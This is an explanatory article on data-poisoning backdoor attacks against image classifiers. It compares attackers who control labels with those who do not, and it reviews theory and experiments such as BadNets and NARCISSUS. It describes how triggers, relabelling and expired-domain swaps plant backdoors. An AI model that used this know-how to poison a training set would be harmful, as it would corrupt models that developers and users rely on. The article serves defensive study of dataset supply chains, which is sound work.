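# Label control in training-data poisoning

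## What it means to control the labels of training data

Data poisoning is an attack on a machine-learning model through its training data. An attacker alters some of the training examples or adds new ones so that the trained model behaves in a way that suits the attacker. In the most common kind of training, each example has an input, such as a photograph, and a label that states what the input shows. Label control is the power to decide which label an example carries. Some attackers can write both the input and the label. Others can add a picture to the training set but can't choose its label, and others can only choose labels for pictures that somebody else collected. Anyone who curates, buys or checks labelled data has reason to care how much an attacker is limited by lacking label control, because it affects where in the supply chain the data should be checked.

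### Training on pairs, and a truck that becomes a deer

Supervised learning, the kind of training that uses labels, starts from $n$ pairs $(x_i, y_i)$, where $x_i$ is an input and $y_i$ is its label, one of a fixed list of classes. Turner, Tsipras and Mądry (2019), in *Label-Consistent Backdoor Attacks*, write the procedure in the usual way. Training looks for the parameters $\theta$ that minimise an average loss:

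$$\frac{\mathcal{L}(\theta; x_1, y_1) + \mathcal{L}(\theta; x_2, y_2) + \dots + \mathcal{L}(\theta; x_n, y_n)}{n}$$

The loss $\mathcal{L}$ is large when the model's answer for $x_i$ disagrees with $y_i$. The formula uses only the pair $(x_i, y_i)$ from each example, so it doesn't account for who took the photograph, who wrote the label, or whether either has changed since. Turner and colleagues add that the usual gradient-based training gives more weight to examples the model currently gets wrong, so a few very hard examples, such as pictures with the wrong label, can change a model more than their number would suggest.

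A backdoor is a planted behaviour that appears only when an input carries the attacker's trigger, which may be a pattern, an object or a phrase. *Label Poisoning is All You Need* (Jha, Hayase and Oh, 2023) gives the example of a model that classifies a truck as a deer when the photograph has a small patch in each corner. An attacker who controls both the images and the labels can produce this result by stamping the patches on some pictures of trucks and labelling them "deer". The developer then trains on the whole set as usual. The model learns from the many unaltered pictures to associate wheels and cabs with "truck", so only the patches can account for the "deer" label in the stamped ones, and the model comes to rely on them. It still classifies ordinary trucks as trucks.

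The stamped pictures are the poisoned examples, which are training examples that an attacker has altered or added to change what the model learns. Deer is the target class, the class the attacker wants the model to assign to inputs with the trigger. If the attacker wants this only for trucks, truck is the source class.

### Four measurements

Two numbers describe how well a backdoor works. Write $f$ for the trained model, $T(x)$ for the input $x$ with the trigger applied, and $t$ for the target class. The attack success rate, in the form that Turner and colleagues give it, is

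$$\text{attack success rate} = \Pr\left[f(T(x)) = t \mid y \neq t\right]$$

or, in words, the share of triggered test inputs from other classes that the model assigns to the target class. Clean accuracy is accuracy on ordinary test inputs:

$$\text{clean accuracy} = \Pr\left[f(x) = y\right]$$

The condition $y \neq t$ excludes real deer from the total. If they were included, then with ten equally common classes, a model with no backdoor that classified every stamped picture correctly would still score 10%.

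An attacker wants both numbers high, because a developer who tests on clean data will reject a model that does badly there. The first well-known backdoor experiments show that such a test can miss a backdoor. Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017), in *BadNets*, made a classifier of handwritten digits misread digits that had one bright pixel in the corner. They tested all 90 combinations of true digit and target digit. Error on clean images was at most 0.17 percentage points higher than for a model trained without the attack. On triggered images, the classifier gave an answer other than the attacker's target at most 0.09% of the time.

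The other two numbers describe how much poison the attack needed. Let $D$ be the training set as the model finally sees it, $P$ the poisoned examples in it, and $D_t$ and $P_t$ the parts of each that carry the target label:

$$\text{global poisoning rate} = \frac{|P|}{|D|} \qquad\qquad \text{target-class poisoning rate} = \frac{|P_t|}{|D_t|}$$

Li, Jiang and colleagues (2020) report in their survey, *Backdoor Learning*, that existing work uses "poisoning rate" to mean the poisoned share of the whole training set. Papers on attackers who must leave labels correct sometimes quote the poisoned share of the target class instead, which can be much larger. CIFAR-10, a standard benchmark, has 50,000 small training pictures in ten equal classes. An attacker who alters 500 of its deer pictures has poisoned 1% of the set and 10% of the class. In a set of the same size with a hundred equal classes,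 500 pictures would still be 1% of the set but would make up the entire target class. An attacker who can only alter existing pictures in the target class can therefore run out of pictures while the poisoned share of the whole set is still small.

A poisoning attack can succeed even when the poisoned share of the whole training set is very small. In *Targeted Backdoor Attacks on Deep Learning Systems Using Data Poisoning* (2017), Chen, Liu and colleagues added about 50 poisoned examples with attacker-chosen labels to a face-recognition set of around 600,000, less than 0.01%, and reached an attack success rate above 90%.

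### Who can change which field

Attackers who control both fields are people well inside the process. In the attack by Gu and colleagues, the attacker is a contractor to whom a user has outsourced training. Chen and colleagues consider a single insider on the team that collects and annotates the data, and Li and colleagues add the supplier of a third-party dataset.

An attacker who controls only the inputs, not the labels, needs no inside access. *Poison Frogs! Targeted Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks* (Shafahi, Huang and colleagues, 2018) describes an attacker who leaves pictures on the web and waits for a data-collection bot to pick them up. It also describes a retailer who gets messages into a spam-filter dataset by emailing people at the organisation that compiles it.

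An attacker may be able to change only the labels when a developer gets them from other people or models. Jha and colleagues name two such cases. In crowd-sourcing, anonymous workers label a developer's pictures for a small fee. In knowledge distillation, one model (the teacher) supplies the labels from which a second model (the student) learns, so someone who shares a corrupted teacher controls the student's labels without changing its pictures. Crowd-sourced labels also contain many unintentional errors, called label noise, and Jha and colleagues argue that colluding workers could hide their false labels among them.

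| Attacker can change | Typical holder of that power | Typical poisoned example |
|---|---|---|
| Input and label | Insider on a data team, dataset supplier, contractor who runs the training | A truck with the trigger, under "deer" |
| Input only | Someone who posts pictures for a scraper to collect, or sends files that others will label | A subtly altered deer, under "deer" |
| Label only | Crowd annotator, provider of a teacher model | An untouched truck, under some other class |

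In federated learning, many parties train on private data and share only model updates. Each participant controls both the inputs and the labels of their own data, and can also use update poisoning, sending a crafted update instead of one obtained by honest training. An attacker who can only poison data usually cannot see the victim's model, and may train a surrogate model to stand in for it while designing the poison.

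### Where the terms came from

Gu and colleagues (2017) did not discuss labels as an obstacle. Their attacker ran the training and set the label of each stamped image to suit the goal. Later that year, Chen and colleagues assumed an attacker with no knowledge of the model or the training data, but still defined a poisoning sample as an input-label pair created by the attacker.

Shafahi and colleagues introduced the term "clean-label" in 2018. They objected that most earlier work had assumed the attacker had some control over labelling, which excludes training sets where human reviewers label each example by how it looks. That control also made it almost trivial to have a particular picture misclassified, because an attacker could add the picture to the training set under the wrong label and let the model memorise it. In their own attack, the poisoned examples are "cleanly labeled by a certified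 authority". The attack uses no trigger and aims to change the model's answer on one chosen, unaltered test picture, so it is targeted poisoning and not a backdoor in the sense used here.

Turner and colleagues applied the restriction to backdoor attacks in 2019, calling such attacks "label-consistent". They listed several earlier names for much the same idea in targeted poisoning, including "defensible", "plausible" and "visually indistinguishable". They also recognized that the restriction makes a backdoor harder to plant, because if the stamped picture really is a deer, the model can learn "deer" from the animal and is unlikely to rely on the patch.

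"Dirty-label" came into use as the opposite of "clean-label". Bhagoji, Chakraborty and colleagues (2018) made an early use of it in *Analyzing Federated Learning through an Adversarial Lens*, where they compared their attack on model updates with "dirty-label data poisoning". By 2020 the two terms were a standard pair. Lyu, Yu and Yang (2020), in *Threats to Federated Learning*, divide data poisoning into clean-label and dirty-label, and cite Gu and colleagues (2017) for the dirty-label kind. Li and colleagues prefer the term "poison-label" to "dirty-label".

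### A mismatched pair need not have an edited label

Many papers distinguish clean-label from dirty-label poisoning by which field of a training example the attacker edited. *HalluProbe* (2026) defines dirty-label poisoning as the kind that "explicitly modifies the labels", and *On the Security and Privacy of Federated Learning* (2025) defines it in nearly the same way. This definition works for an insider who relabels a truck image as "deer", but it fails in a slightly different case.

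An attacker can carry out a dirty-label attack without controlling the labels. Suppose a dataset lists web addresses with a label for each, and one address labeled "deer" points to a photograph of a deer. The attacker gains control of that address, perhaps by buying an expired domain that the dataset still indexes (a route that *SAGE* (2026) describes), and replaces the photograph with one of a stamped truck. The label stays the same, but a developer who now downloads the dataset trains on a stamped truck labeled "deer". This is the same pair the insider would have made, so it has the same effect on the loss. A reviewer who opened the file would see the error immediately.

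*SAGE* describes clean-label attacks as leaving the original labels intact and keeping each poisoned example consistent with its label. The swapped picture keeps the original label but is not consistent with it.

"Dirty-label" is therefore better used to describe the finished pair, an altered example whose label does not match its content. Several existing definitions support this usage. Li and colleagues compare the image's true class with the label it carries, regardless of who edited what. Turner and colleagues call an attack label-consistent if every poisoned example appears correctly labelled to a human. *Data Poisoning and Leakage Analysis in Federated Learning* (2024) counts inserting or replacing examples under the desired label as dirty-label poisoning, which covers the swapped truck.

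Kirci and Gursoy (2025), in *Strategic Sample Selection for Improved Clean-Label Backdoor Attacks in Text Classification*, distinguish clean-label from dirty-label attacks by the class that the chosen examples had before the attack. They illustrate a dirty-label example with a tweet full of hate speech that is labeled "no hate speech" in the training set, which anyone who reads the tweet can tell is wrong.

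On this reading, a label-only attack, which changes labels but not inputs, normally also produces dirty-label examples. Lyu and colleagues accordingly treat label flipping (replacing correct labels with wrong ones, usually changing one chosen class to another) as a common form of dirty-label poisoning. In their example, the attacker relabels every 1 in a set of handwritten digits as a 7 and leaves the images unchanged.

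A clean label also does not imply a clean input. *A Survey on Poisoning Attacks Against Supervised Machine Learning* (2022) notes that only one of the clean-label attacks it covers leaves the training examples unmodified, and that attack reorders the data. The rest alter the image and rely on nobody objecting to the change. Turner and colleagues show that increasing the same kind of distortion takes an image from slightly perturbed to visibly incorrect, at which point the label no longer matches the image even though nobody has changed the label. Hidden-trigger attacks are clean-label attacks that give a reviewer even less to find, because their training examples do not show the trigger used later.

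How much an attacker is limited by controlling only inputs depends largely on when the labels are assigned. If somebody labels the picture after the attacker has altered it, they will label the stamped truck "truck" and the attack fails. Shafahi and colleagues assume this order, and Lyu and colleagues likewise describe a process that certifies each example as belonging to its class. If the picture was labeled before the attacker altered it and nobody checks it again, the lack of label control does not stop the attack. Published experiments on "clean-label" attackers therefore usually require both that the attacker cannot choose the label and that the label still looks right. An insider with full label control may also choose to keep the labels looking right, to get past a reviewer.

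### NIST's "label limit"

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) publishes a voluntary taxonomy of attacks on AI systems. The current edition, *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), lists six attacker capabilities for predictive models. Five are powers, such as control of training data or source code. The sixth, "label limit", is a restriction, which the glossary defines as a "capability with which an attacker does not control the labels of training samples".

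The taxonomy lists "label limit" as a capability, although it is a restriction that makes an attacker weaker. This can confuse a reader who skims the list. The main text explains more clearly that clean-label poisoning assumes the attacker has no control over the labels of the poisoned samples, while regular poisoning assumes that control.

This definition depends on what the attacker can access. Taken literally, it would count the swapped truck as clean-label poisoning, because whoever swapped it never controlled the label. Vassilev and colleagues probably do not intend that. Their example of the clean-label setting is malware classification. Attackers submit files to a threat-intelligence platform, and anti-virus signatures or other external methods then supply the labels, so each label depends on the file's content.

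The glossary in the NIST document by Vassilev and colleagues has no entry for "clean-label" or "dirty-label", but it does define "label flipping", which it limits to adversaries who can change only the training labels. The body of the document uses the phrase more loosely, for an adversary who generates training examples with incorrect or altered labels. Anyone who writes these terms into a contract or an audit standard would do well to specify which fields they mean. The numbered index of attack types also needs some care, because NIST's publication page for the document has carried a notice since June 2025 of an error on page x, where the index begins.

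Vassilev and colleagues write that clean-label backdoor attacks typically require more poisoned examples to be effective but assume a more realistic attacker. In that passage, they do not specify how many more.

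## What theory says about attackers who cannot choose labels

Even a classifier with two weights can show why a clean-label attacker might need more poisoned examples than a dirty-label attacker, and what the clean-label attacker would have to do to succeed with as few.

### A model with two features

Suppose the classifier sees two facts about each picture. The content $c$ is $+1$ if the picture shows the target class and $-1$ if it shows anything else. The trigger $t$ is 1 if the attacker's patch is present and 0 if it isn't. Training sets the two weights in the score

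$$s = w_c\,c + w_t\,t$$

and the classifier answers "target class" when $s$ is positive. With deer as the target class, an ordinary deer scores $w_c$ and an ordinary truck scores $-w_c$, so any positive $w_c$ gets both right. A truck with the patch scores $w_t - w_c$. The backdoor works on that truck only if $w_t$ exceeds $w_c$.

| Training example | $c$ | $t$ | Label | Fits the label when |
|---|---|---|---|---|
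| Ordinary deer | $+1$ | 0 | deer | $w_c > 0$ |
| Ordinary truck | $-1$ | 0 | truck | $w_c > 0$ |
| Dirty-label: stamped truck | $-1$ | 1 | deer | $w_t > w_c$ |
| Clean-label: stamped deer | $+1$ | 1 | deer | $w_t > -w_c$ |

The dirty-label example is a stamped truck with the same two features in training as at test time, so a model that fits its false label has the backdoor the attacker wants. The stamped deer adds no condition beyond those the ordinary pictures impose, because its score is positive even with $w_t = 0$.

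Nothing in the table depends on the number of poisoned examples. For example, suppose a learner finds the weights with the smallest sum of squares that score every training example at least 1 on the correct side of zero. On clean data, those weights are $w_c = 1$ and $w_t = 0$. Adding one dirty-label example changes them to $w_c = 1$ and $w_t = 2$, while adding a million clean-label examples doesn't change them. This makes it less surprising that Chen and colleagues needed so few mislabelled faces.

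### How hard each example pulls

Real training gets to its weights in small steps, and the size of each example's contribution depends on its label. Classifiers usually train on the cross-entropy loss, $-\ln p$, where $p$ is the probability that the model currently gives to the example's assigned label. Its slope with respect to that label's score is

$$\frac{\partial(-\ln p)}{\partial s} = -(1-p)$$

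so the example pulls the score upward with strength $1-p$. If the picture carries the trigger, the trigger's weight feels the same pull.

Now take a model that has learned what deer look like. It gives a stamped deer a probability of 0.98 of being a deer, and the picture pulls with strength 0.02. It gives a stamped truck a probability of 0.01 of being a deer, and if the label says "deer", that picture pulls with strength 0.99. At that moment one dirty-label example does the work of about fifty clean-label ones. It also pushes $w_c$ down while it pushes $w_t$ up, which closes the gap from both ends. (Fifty is not a general exchange rate, since both strengths change at every step.)

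At the start of training there is no such difference. An untrained model with ten classes gives each of them a probability of roughly 0.1, whatever the picture, so a stamped deer and a stamped truck, both labelled "deer", pull with the same strength of about 0.9. For a short period, before the model learns to distinguish deer from trucks, a clean-label attacker's trigger therefore gains weight as fast as it would with false labels.

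In the two-feature model, that period is too short. Each clean-label example has $c = t = 1$ and raises both weights by the same amount, while each ordinary example raises only $w_c$. If both weights start at zero, $w_t$ never overtakes $w_c$, even if the attacker stamps nearly every picture in the set.

I would not apply that conclusion to photographs, where a patch that always looks the same may be much easier to learn than all the shapes a deer can take. We can represent this in the model with a stronger trigger, setting $t$ to 10 instead of 1 when the patch is present. Each clean-label example then adds a hundred times as much to the trigger's part of the score, and at a poisoning rate of 2% the trigger would outweigh the content early in training. The content weight would overtake it again only if training went on long enough.

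The attacker can also weaken the content, as Turner and colleagues did when they made poisoned pictures harder to classify. Suppose a slight alteration leaves a deer looking like a deer to a person but changes the $c$ that the model receives from $+1$ to $-0.5$. For the model, the example is now mislabelled, and the label "deer" fits only if $w_t > 0.5\,w_c$. At $c = -1$, the condition is the same as for a stamped truck.

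### What an adversary may corrupt

The two-feature model describes one simple learner, whereas work in learning theory mostly concerns what the best possible learner could achieve, usually in Leslie Valiant's "probably approximately correct" (PAC) model. In the PAC model, the learner receives examples drawn independently from an unknown distribution, each labelled by an unknown target function from a known class. It must, with high probability, return a function with a small error rate on new draws. Several kinds of adversary can be added to this setting, and $\eta$ denotes the share of examples that each may corrupt.

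| Adversary | May corrupt | Main result |
|---|---|---|
| Random classification noise | Each label, flipped by chance with probability $\eta < 1/2$ | Many efficient algorithms can still reach any accuracy |
| Adversarial label noise | The labels of a share $\eta$ that it chooses | Worst-case error about $2\eta$ |
| Malicious noise | Input and label of a random share $\eta$ | Worst-case error $\eta/(1-\eta)$ |
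| Nasty noise | Input and label of a share $\eta$ that it chooses | Worst-case error $2\eta$ |
| Correctly labelled additions | Nothing, but it may add examples with true labels | Low overall error, but it can often force chosen mistakes |

Random label noise does little lasting damage because it doesn't depend on the input. If each label is flipped with probability $\eta < 1/2$, a function with true error $e$ disagrees with the noisy labels at a rate of $\eta + (1-2\eta)e$. This rate is lowest when $e = 0$, so a learner with enough data can still identify the correct function.

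An adversary who picks the corruptions can destroy that advantage. *Is nasty noise actually harder than malicious noise?* (Blanc, Huang and colleagues, 2025) gives the classic limits for learners that return a deterministic rule: $\eta/(1-\eta)$ for malicious noise, due to Kearns and Li, and $2\eta$ for nasty noise, due to Bshouty and others. A small example gives both numbers. Suppose two functions in the class differ on a single input, which appears with probability $q$. If the training labels for that input split evenly, the learner can only guess, and a wrong guess gives an error rate of $q$.

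The malicious adversary cannot choose which examples it gets, but it can turn all of them into copies of the disputed input with the false label. If it corrupts a fraction $\eta$ of the data, and the disputed input makes up a fraction $q$ of the clean data, the false copies balance the honest ones when $\eta = (1-\eta)q$, or $q = \eta/(1-\eta)$. The nasty adversary sees the whole sample first and can balance the labels by overwriting half of the honest copies with false ones, which works up to $q = 2\eta$. With 10% of the data corrupted, the largest $q$ each adversary can balance is about 11% for the malicious one and 20% for the nasty one.

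In this example the nasty adversary changed only labels. An adversary limited to choosing labels can therefore force the same error of about $2\eta$, so the table gives both the same figure. Neither adversary can force much more error than this on a learner with unlimited time and data, because the learner can pick the function that disagrees with the fewest training examples. The true function disagrees with at most a share $\eta$ of the examples, and the chosen function disagrees with no more than that, so the two functions differ on at most a share $2\eta$. By this measure, an adversary who already chooses the labels gains nothing by also controlling the inputs.

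Blanc and colleagues prove that if an efficient algorithm can learn a class under malicious noise, whatever the distribution of inputs, then an efficient algorithm can learn it under nasty noise at the same rate, with the expected rise in error. This does not hold for a fixed, known distribution if one-way functions exist (a standard assumption in cryptography). In that case, for any ratio $r$ there is a class that efficient algorithms can learn at malicious rate $\eta$ but cannot learn even to 51% accuracy at nasty rate $\eta/r$. The gap shrinks to a factor of two for algorithms whose output doesn't change when the same input is added twice with opposite labels. Both adversaries have full label control, so the comparison measures the value of choosing *which* examples to corrupt. An attacker may therefore gain from selecting pictures carefully, with or without false labels.

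### An attacker who only tells the truth

The closest match to a clean-label attacker is in *Robust learning under clean-label attack* (Blum, Hanneke and colleagues, 2021). The attacker knows the target function, the training set and the test input $x$ that it wants the model to get wrong. It can add any number of examples, but the target function must label each one. This is targeted poisoning without a trigger. The measure of damage is the attackable rate, the probability that, for a random test input, some set of correctly labeled additions would cause a mistake.

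Adding correctly labeled examples can't raise the overall error rate much. If the learner's function class contains the target function, a learner that fits all its training data has an error of roughly $d/m$ after training on $m$ examples, up to a logarithmic factor, with or without the attack. Here $d$ is the class's VC dimension, the size of the largest set of inputs that its functions can label in every possible way.

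The attackable rate can still be very high, depending on how the learner chooses among functions that fit the training data. Blum and colleagues give an example in which the inputs are numbers between 0 and 1, each function marks one interval as positive, and every input is truly negative. One learner returns the longest interval that contains no negative training example. The attacker adds correctly labeled negatives to every other gap until the gap around $x$ is the longest, and the learner then calls $x$ positive. If no single number has nonzero probability, this attack works on every input outside the training set. Another learner returns the shortest interval that covers the positive training examples, and its attackable rate falls roughly as $1/m$.

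Blum and colleagues prove that for some classes, including linear classifiers in two or more dimensions, no learner can keep the attackable rate low for every distribution, however large the training set. In their three-dimensional construction, the training data are all positive and lie on one circle on a sphere. The attacker adds correctly labeled negatives from a second circle that touches the first only at $x$. The data are then equally consistent with $x$ being positive, like the first circle, or negative, like the second, so the learner misclassifies $x$ half the time.

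The proof relies on inputs that lie exactly on the boundary between classes. A gap between the classes makes the problem solvable, but the number of examples needed can grow exponentially with the dimension $n$. Even one added example can beat a support vector machine, which picks the boundary farthest from both classes. On the worst distribution, it cannot keep the expected attackable rate down to $\varepsilon$ with fewer than

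$$\frac{e^{n/128}}{768\,\varepsilon}$$

training examples. A CIFAR-10 picture has 3,072 pixel values. Taking that as $n$ and 5% as $\varepsilon$ gives about 690 million examples. Natural pictures are surely easier than the worst distribution, so this is a warning about what one can't prove rather than a forecast.

If the budget is unlimited, the ability to assign false labels makes an attacker much more powerful. For some classes, such as rectangles with sides parallel to the axes, a learner can return the smallest region that contains every known positive. Correctly labelled additions can only expand that region towards the true one, so they never make the learner less accurate. An attacker with false labels could add a second data set, as large as the real one and labelled by a different function, and no learner could tell which was genuine.

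With a limited budget, the advantage of choosing labels nearly disappears in the worst case. If the attacker may add at most $t$ examples, Blum and colleagues split the data at random into $10t+1$ blocks, train a model on each and take a majority vote. At most $t$ blocks contain poison, so the majority can be wrong only if at least $4t+1$ models trained on clean blocks are also wrong. This holds whatever labels the attacker uses. The method needs about $dt/\varepsilon$ examples, up to logarithmic factors, against either attacker, and for some classes no method can succeed with substantially fewer, even when every added label is true. Blum and colleagues conclude that clean labels don't make the problem fundamentally easier in the worst case, though they can for particular algorithms or classes.

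This result is compatible with the two-feature model, where the attack failed completely without label control, because the two attackers have different powers and goals. Blum and colleagues' attacker can invent any input and fit it to one known test case. The attacker in the two-feature model can only stamp a fixed patch on ordinary deer images, and wants the patch to work on every truck image. How much an attacker loses by not controlling labels seems to depend largely on how freely it can design the inputs.

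### Spare capacity and backdoors

Bounds on average error hardly register a backdoor, because stamped trucks almost never turn up among ordinary inputs.

Manoj and Blum (2021) built a theory for this case in *Excess Capacity and Backdoor Poisoning*. They define the "memorization capacity" of a class of functions as the largest number of separate sets of irrelevant inputs to which the class can assign any combination of labels while still agreeing with the true function on ordinary data. In their setting, a backdoor attack exists if and only if this capacity is at least one when counted over the sets that the attacker's permitted triggers can produce.

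The two-feature model has such capacity because every ordinary picture has $t = 0$, which leaves $w_t$ free for the attacker to use. More generally, if ordinary data occupy only $s$ of the $d$ dimensions available to a linear classifier, the capacity is at least $d - s$. When $d is large enough compared with $s$, a random direction will work as a trigger, so the attacker need not know where the data lie. But a linear classifier whose data fill a whole convex region may have no spare capacity. The number of poisoned examples required depends on the complexity of the class and the success rate the attacker wants, but not on the amount of clean data, so the poisoned share can be vanishingly small.

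Manoj and Blum assume mislabelled examples throughout and treat clean-label attacks as a separate line of work, but their definitions imply a limit on those attacks too. Their triggers never change the true class of ordinary inputs, so the true function already fits every deer image that carries the trigger and is labelled "deer". A learner guaranteed only to fit its training data may return that function, which has no backdoor. Both kinds of attacker therefore need the model to have spare capacity, but that capacity guarantees that a successful attack exists only if the attacker can use false labels.

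The false labels can also reveal the attack. In the two-feature example, the weights that fit the dirty-label picture have a combined length of $\sqrt{5}$, compared with 1 on clean data. Manoj and Blum prove that if the trigger moves inputs no farther than the margin between the classes, a learner with a suitable cap on its weights cannot reach zero loss on a sufficiently contaminated set. The remaining loss would alert a developer who knew that clean data should give zero loss, but few developers know this in practice.

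### Risk bounds, with and without relabelling

Wang, Xian and colleagues (2024), in *Demystifying Poisoning Backdoor Attacks from a Statistical Perspective*, drop the assumption of a perfect fit. Their attacker takes a random share $\rho$ of the training set, shifts each input by the same trigger vector and relabels it as the target class, whatever it was before. For squared or absolute error, their upper bound has the form

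$$\text{risk on triggered inputs} \;\le\; \frac{r + C\,h}{\rho}$$

where $r$ is the model's risk on the poisoned mixture it trained on and $C$ is a constant. The term $h$ is the chance that an ordinary input lies at least a quarter of the trigger's length from the average of its class, measured along the trigger's direction. A good trigger makes $h$ small by pointing where ordinary data are scarce.

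The proof assumes that ordinary inputs become rarer with distance from their class average, and that the trigger is long enough compared with the gap between the two averages. If the data follow a bell curve in every direction, the best trigger points along the direction of least variation, and its squared length must grow in proportion to $\ln n$ for $n$ training examples. If the data don't vary in some direction, a trigger of any size in that direction works. Wang and colleagues use this to explain why triggers too faint for people to see can succeed.

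Dividing by $\rho$ makes the bound loose at low poisoning rates, and Wang and colleagues leave open when an attack can succeed as $\rho$ shrinks to zero. They also suggest in an appendix that their method would extend to clean-label attacks, which seems optimistic to me. The factor $1/\rho$ arises because triggered inputs of every class make up a share $\rho$ of the training set, so a model that does well on the whole set must do fairly well on them. A clean-label training set contains stamped deer but no stamped trucks, so good performance on it doesn't guarantee anything about stamped trucks without a further assumption.

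Yu, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Generalization Bound and New Algorithm for Clean-Label Backdoor Attack*, identify the same obstacle and supply the assumptions. They first show that the attack need not harm clean accuracy. With $\alpha$ as the target-class poisoning rate and $N$ as the size of the training set, the bound for a network of fixed size is

$$\text{clean error} \;\le\; \frac{4-2\alpha}{1-\alpha}\,(\text{error on the poisoned training set}) + O\!\left(\frac{1}{\sqrt{N}}\right)$$

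This holds for any trigger. At $\alpha = 10\%$, the multiplier is about 4.2.

For the backdoor itself, Yu and colleagues bound the error on triggered inputs by a multiple of the training loss divided by $\alpha$, plus terms that are small only under three conditions:

- The trigger must mislead a model trained on clean data, so that this model gives stamped deer a low probability of being deer.
- The trigger must look much the same whichever class it lands on.
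- The change that poisoning makes to the model's score for the target class must be nearly the same for the trigger alone as for a picture that carries it. Yu and colleagues argue that a "shortcut" achieves this, meaning a pattern so regular that a very simple classifier could separate the poisoned pictures by it.

The requirement to mislead a clean model matches the move from $c = +1$ towards $c = -1$ in the two-feature model, because it gives the stamped deer a label that the model can't fit from content alone. The other two conditions ensure that what the model learns from deer also applies to trucks. The bound uses the cross-entropy loss rather than a count of mistakes because a model that barely classifies the stamped deer correctly may not have learned the trigger well enough to apply it elsewhere. The conditions are sufficient but apparently not necessary, since a trigger that varied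 widely from picture to picture still worked about 80% of the time in Yu and colleagues' own tests.

### From bounds to deep networks

None of these bounds can give a success rate for a real image classifier. In Yu and colleagues' clean-error bound, the term that shrinks as $N$ increases also grows with the network's width and depth. For ten classes, 50,000 images, a target-class poisoning rate of 10% and a network 500 units wide and 18 layers deep, that term is about 141 times an unstated constant. An error rate can't exceed 1, so the bound is uninformative unless the constant is very small.

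Spare capacity is no better for distinguishing deep networks. Large networks can memorise even random labels, so nearly all of them presumably have room for a backdoor. Many functions fit the training data, and whether a clean-label attack uses that room depends on which one the training procedure reaches. Manoj and Blum's theory allows any of them. The gradient argument suggests that the order in which a network learns content and trigger matters a good deal, but it can't be used to predict the order for a particular architecture and data set. None of these results gives the number of clean-label examples that would replace one dirty-label example in a deep network.

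## Experiments that compare both attackers at the same budget

Experiments can measure how many clean-label examples it takes to match the effect of a given number of dirty-label ones, a question that theory leaves open. A fair test keeps the trigger, the number of poisoned examples and the training procedure the same, and changes only whether the attacker may alter labels. Several of the most useful figures come from papers that propose a stronger attack and run the plain clean-label and dirty-label attacks as baselines.

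### Twenty-five pictures

In *NARCISSUS*, Zeng, Pan and colleagues (2022) planted backdoors in a standard image classifier by poisoning 25 of CIFAR-10's 50,000 training pictures. For the dirty-label version, they stamped a trigger on pictures from other classes and relabelled them "bird", the target class. For the clean-label version, they stamped the same trigger on 25 pictures of birds. They used two triggers that were not tuned to the data: the small patch from Gu and colleagues' *BadNets*, and a faint overlay called Blend, which follows Chen and colleagues.

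With the patch, the attack success rate was 88.12% with altered labels and 2.60% without. With the overlay, it was 77.99% and 1.40%. The rate was 0.44% for a model trained on unpoisoned data, so the clean-label attacks barely raised it. These are averages of three runs with no measure of spread, but differences of 86 and 77 percentage points are unlikely to be due to chance. Clean accuracy was between 94.3% and 94.9% in all four cases, compared with 95.6% without poison.

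The two attackers also unavoidably differ in which pictures they stamp, because a stamped truck can't be correctly labeled "bird". The comparison therefore measures the full effect of losing label control, including the restriction to pictures from the target class.

Zeng and colleagues report another matched pair with a trigger called Smooth, which avoids the sharp pixel-to-pixel changes that some detectors check for. Smooth isn't a plain trigger, because its designers optimised its pattern, but both versions of the attack used it. With 400 poisoned pictures, the success rate was 90.13% with altered labels and 12.71% without them.

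| Training set | Trigger | Poisoned pictures | Success, altered labels | Success, correct labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | BadNets patch | 25 | 88.12% | 2.60% |
| CIFAR-10 | Blend | 25 | 77.99% | 1.40% |
| CIFAR-10 | Smooth | 400 | 90.13% | 12.71% |
| PubFig | BadNets patch | 3 | 0.00% | 0.00% |
| PubFig | Blend | 3 | 30.17% | 1.55% |
| Tiny-ImageNet | BadNets patch | 50 | 0.39% | 0.23% |
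| Tiny-ImageNet | Blend | 50 | 0.47% | 0.52% |

### When both attackers fail

The PubFig results in the last four rows are very different. PubFig has 12,454 photographs of 83 celebrities, and Zeng and colleagues poisoned only three of the photographs. The patch never worked, with or without false labels. Label control still helped the overlay, which worked on about 30% of test pictures when the attacker used false labels and on almost none otherwise.

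On Tiny-ImageNet, which has 100,000 pictures in 200 classes, all four success rates are around or below the 0.5% that random guessing would give. Since neither attack works, the experiment can't show whether label control helps on this dataset. The dirty-label attacker failed despite having twice as many poisoned pictures as on CIFAR-10, and the same share of the training set, so a budget that is ample on one dataset can be far too small on another.

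Huang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Poisoning-based Backdoor Attacks for Arbitrary Target Label with Positive Triggers*, used larger but unequal budgets. Their dirty-label attacker poisoned 1% of the training set and their clean-label attacker 10%. Both attackers targeted every class, each with its own patch, which divided the poison among the classes. On CIFAR-10, each class received about 50 mislabelled pictures from the dirty-label attacker or 500 correctly labelled ones from the clean-label attacker.

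Despite having ten times the budget, the clean-label attacker usually did much worse. Success fell from 99.32% to 46.28% on SVHN (house-number digits), from 23.6% to 0.03% on GTSRB (43 classes of traffic sign), and from 94.71% to 10.84% on CIFAR-10. The paper's text gives the first CIFAR-10 figure as 84.38%, which is still far above 10.84%. At equal budgets, the gaps on these three datasets would presumably be wider. On Tiny-ImageNet, where each target class had only five mislabelled pictures, both versions again failed, with success rates of 0.23% and 0.83%.

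Huang and colleagues report that the clean-label patch still failed on GTSRB and Tiny-ImageNet, the datasets with many classes, when they raised the poisoned share to 50%.

### The budget for equal success

The CIFAR-10 pairs show how much worse an attacker does without label control when given the same number of pictures. NIST says that clean-label backdoors typically need more poisoned examples, but measuring how many more an attacker would need to do equally well requires varying the budget, which these pairs don't do.

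Turner and colleagues, at MIT, compared the two attackers by reproducing the attack by Gu and colleagues on CIFAR-10. With false labels, about 75 poisoned pictures were enough for a very successful attack. With correct labels, the same attack was ineffective below 300 pictures. Even at 1,250, which is 25% of the target class, it passed 50% success for only one of the ten possible target classes. For the other nine, an attacker who can't change labels must therefore need more than about 17 times as many pictures to match the false-label attack.

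Zeng and colleagues tested the plain clean-label attacks with more poisoned pictures. On CIFAR-10, success passed 90% once the attacker had stamped about 70% of the target class, or 3,500 pictures. That is about 140 times the 25 mislabelled pictures that gave 88% success. The ratio is rough because the two success rates differ slightly and fewer than 3,500 pictures might have been enough to reach 88%.

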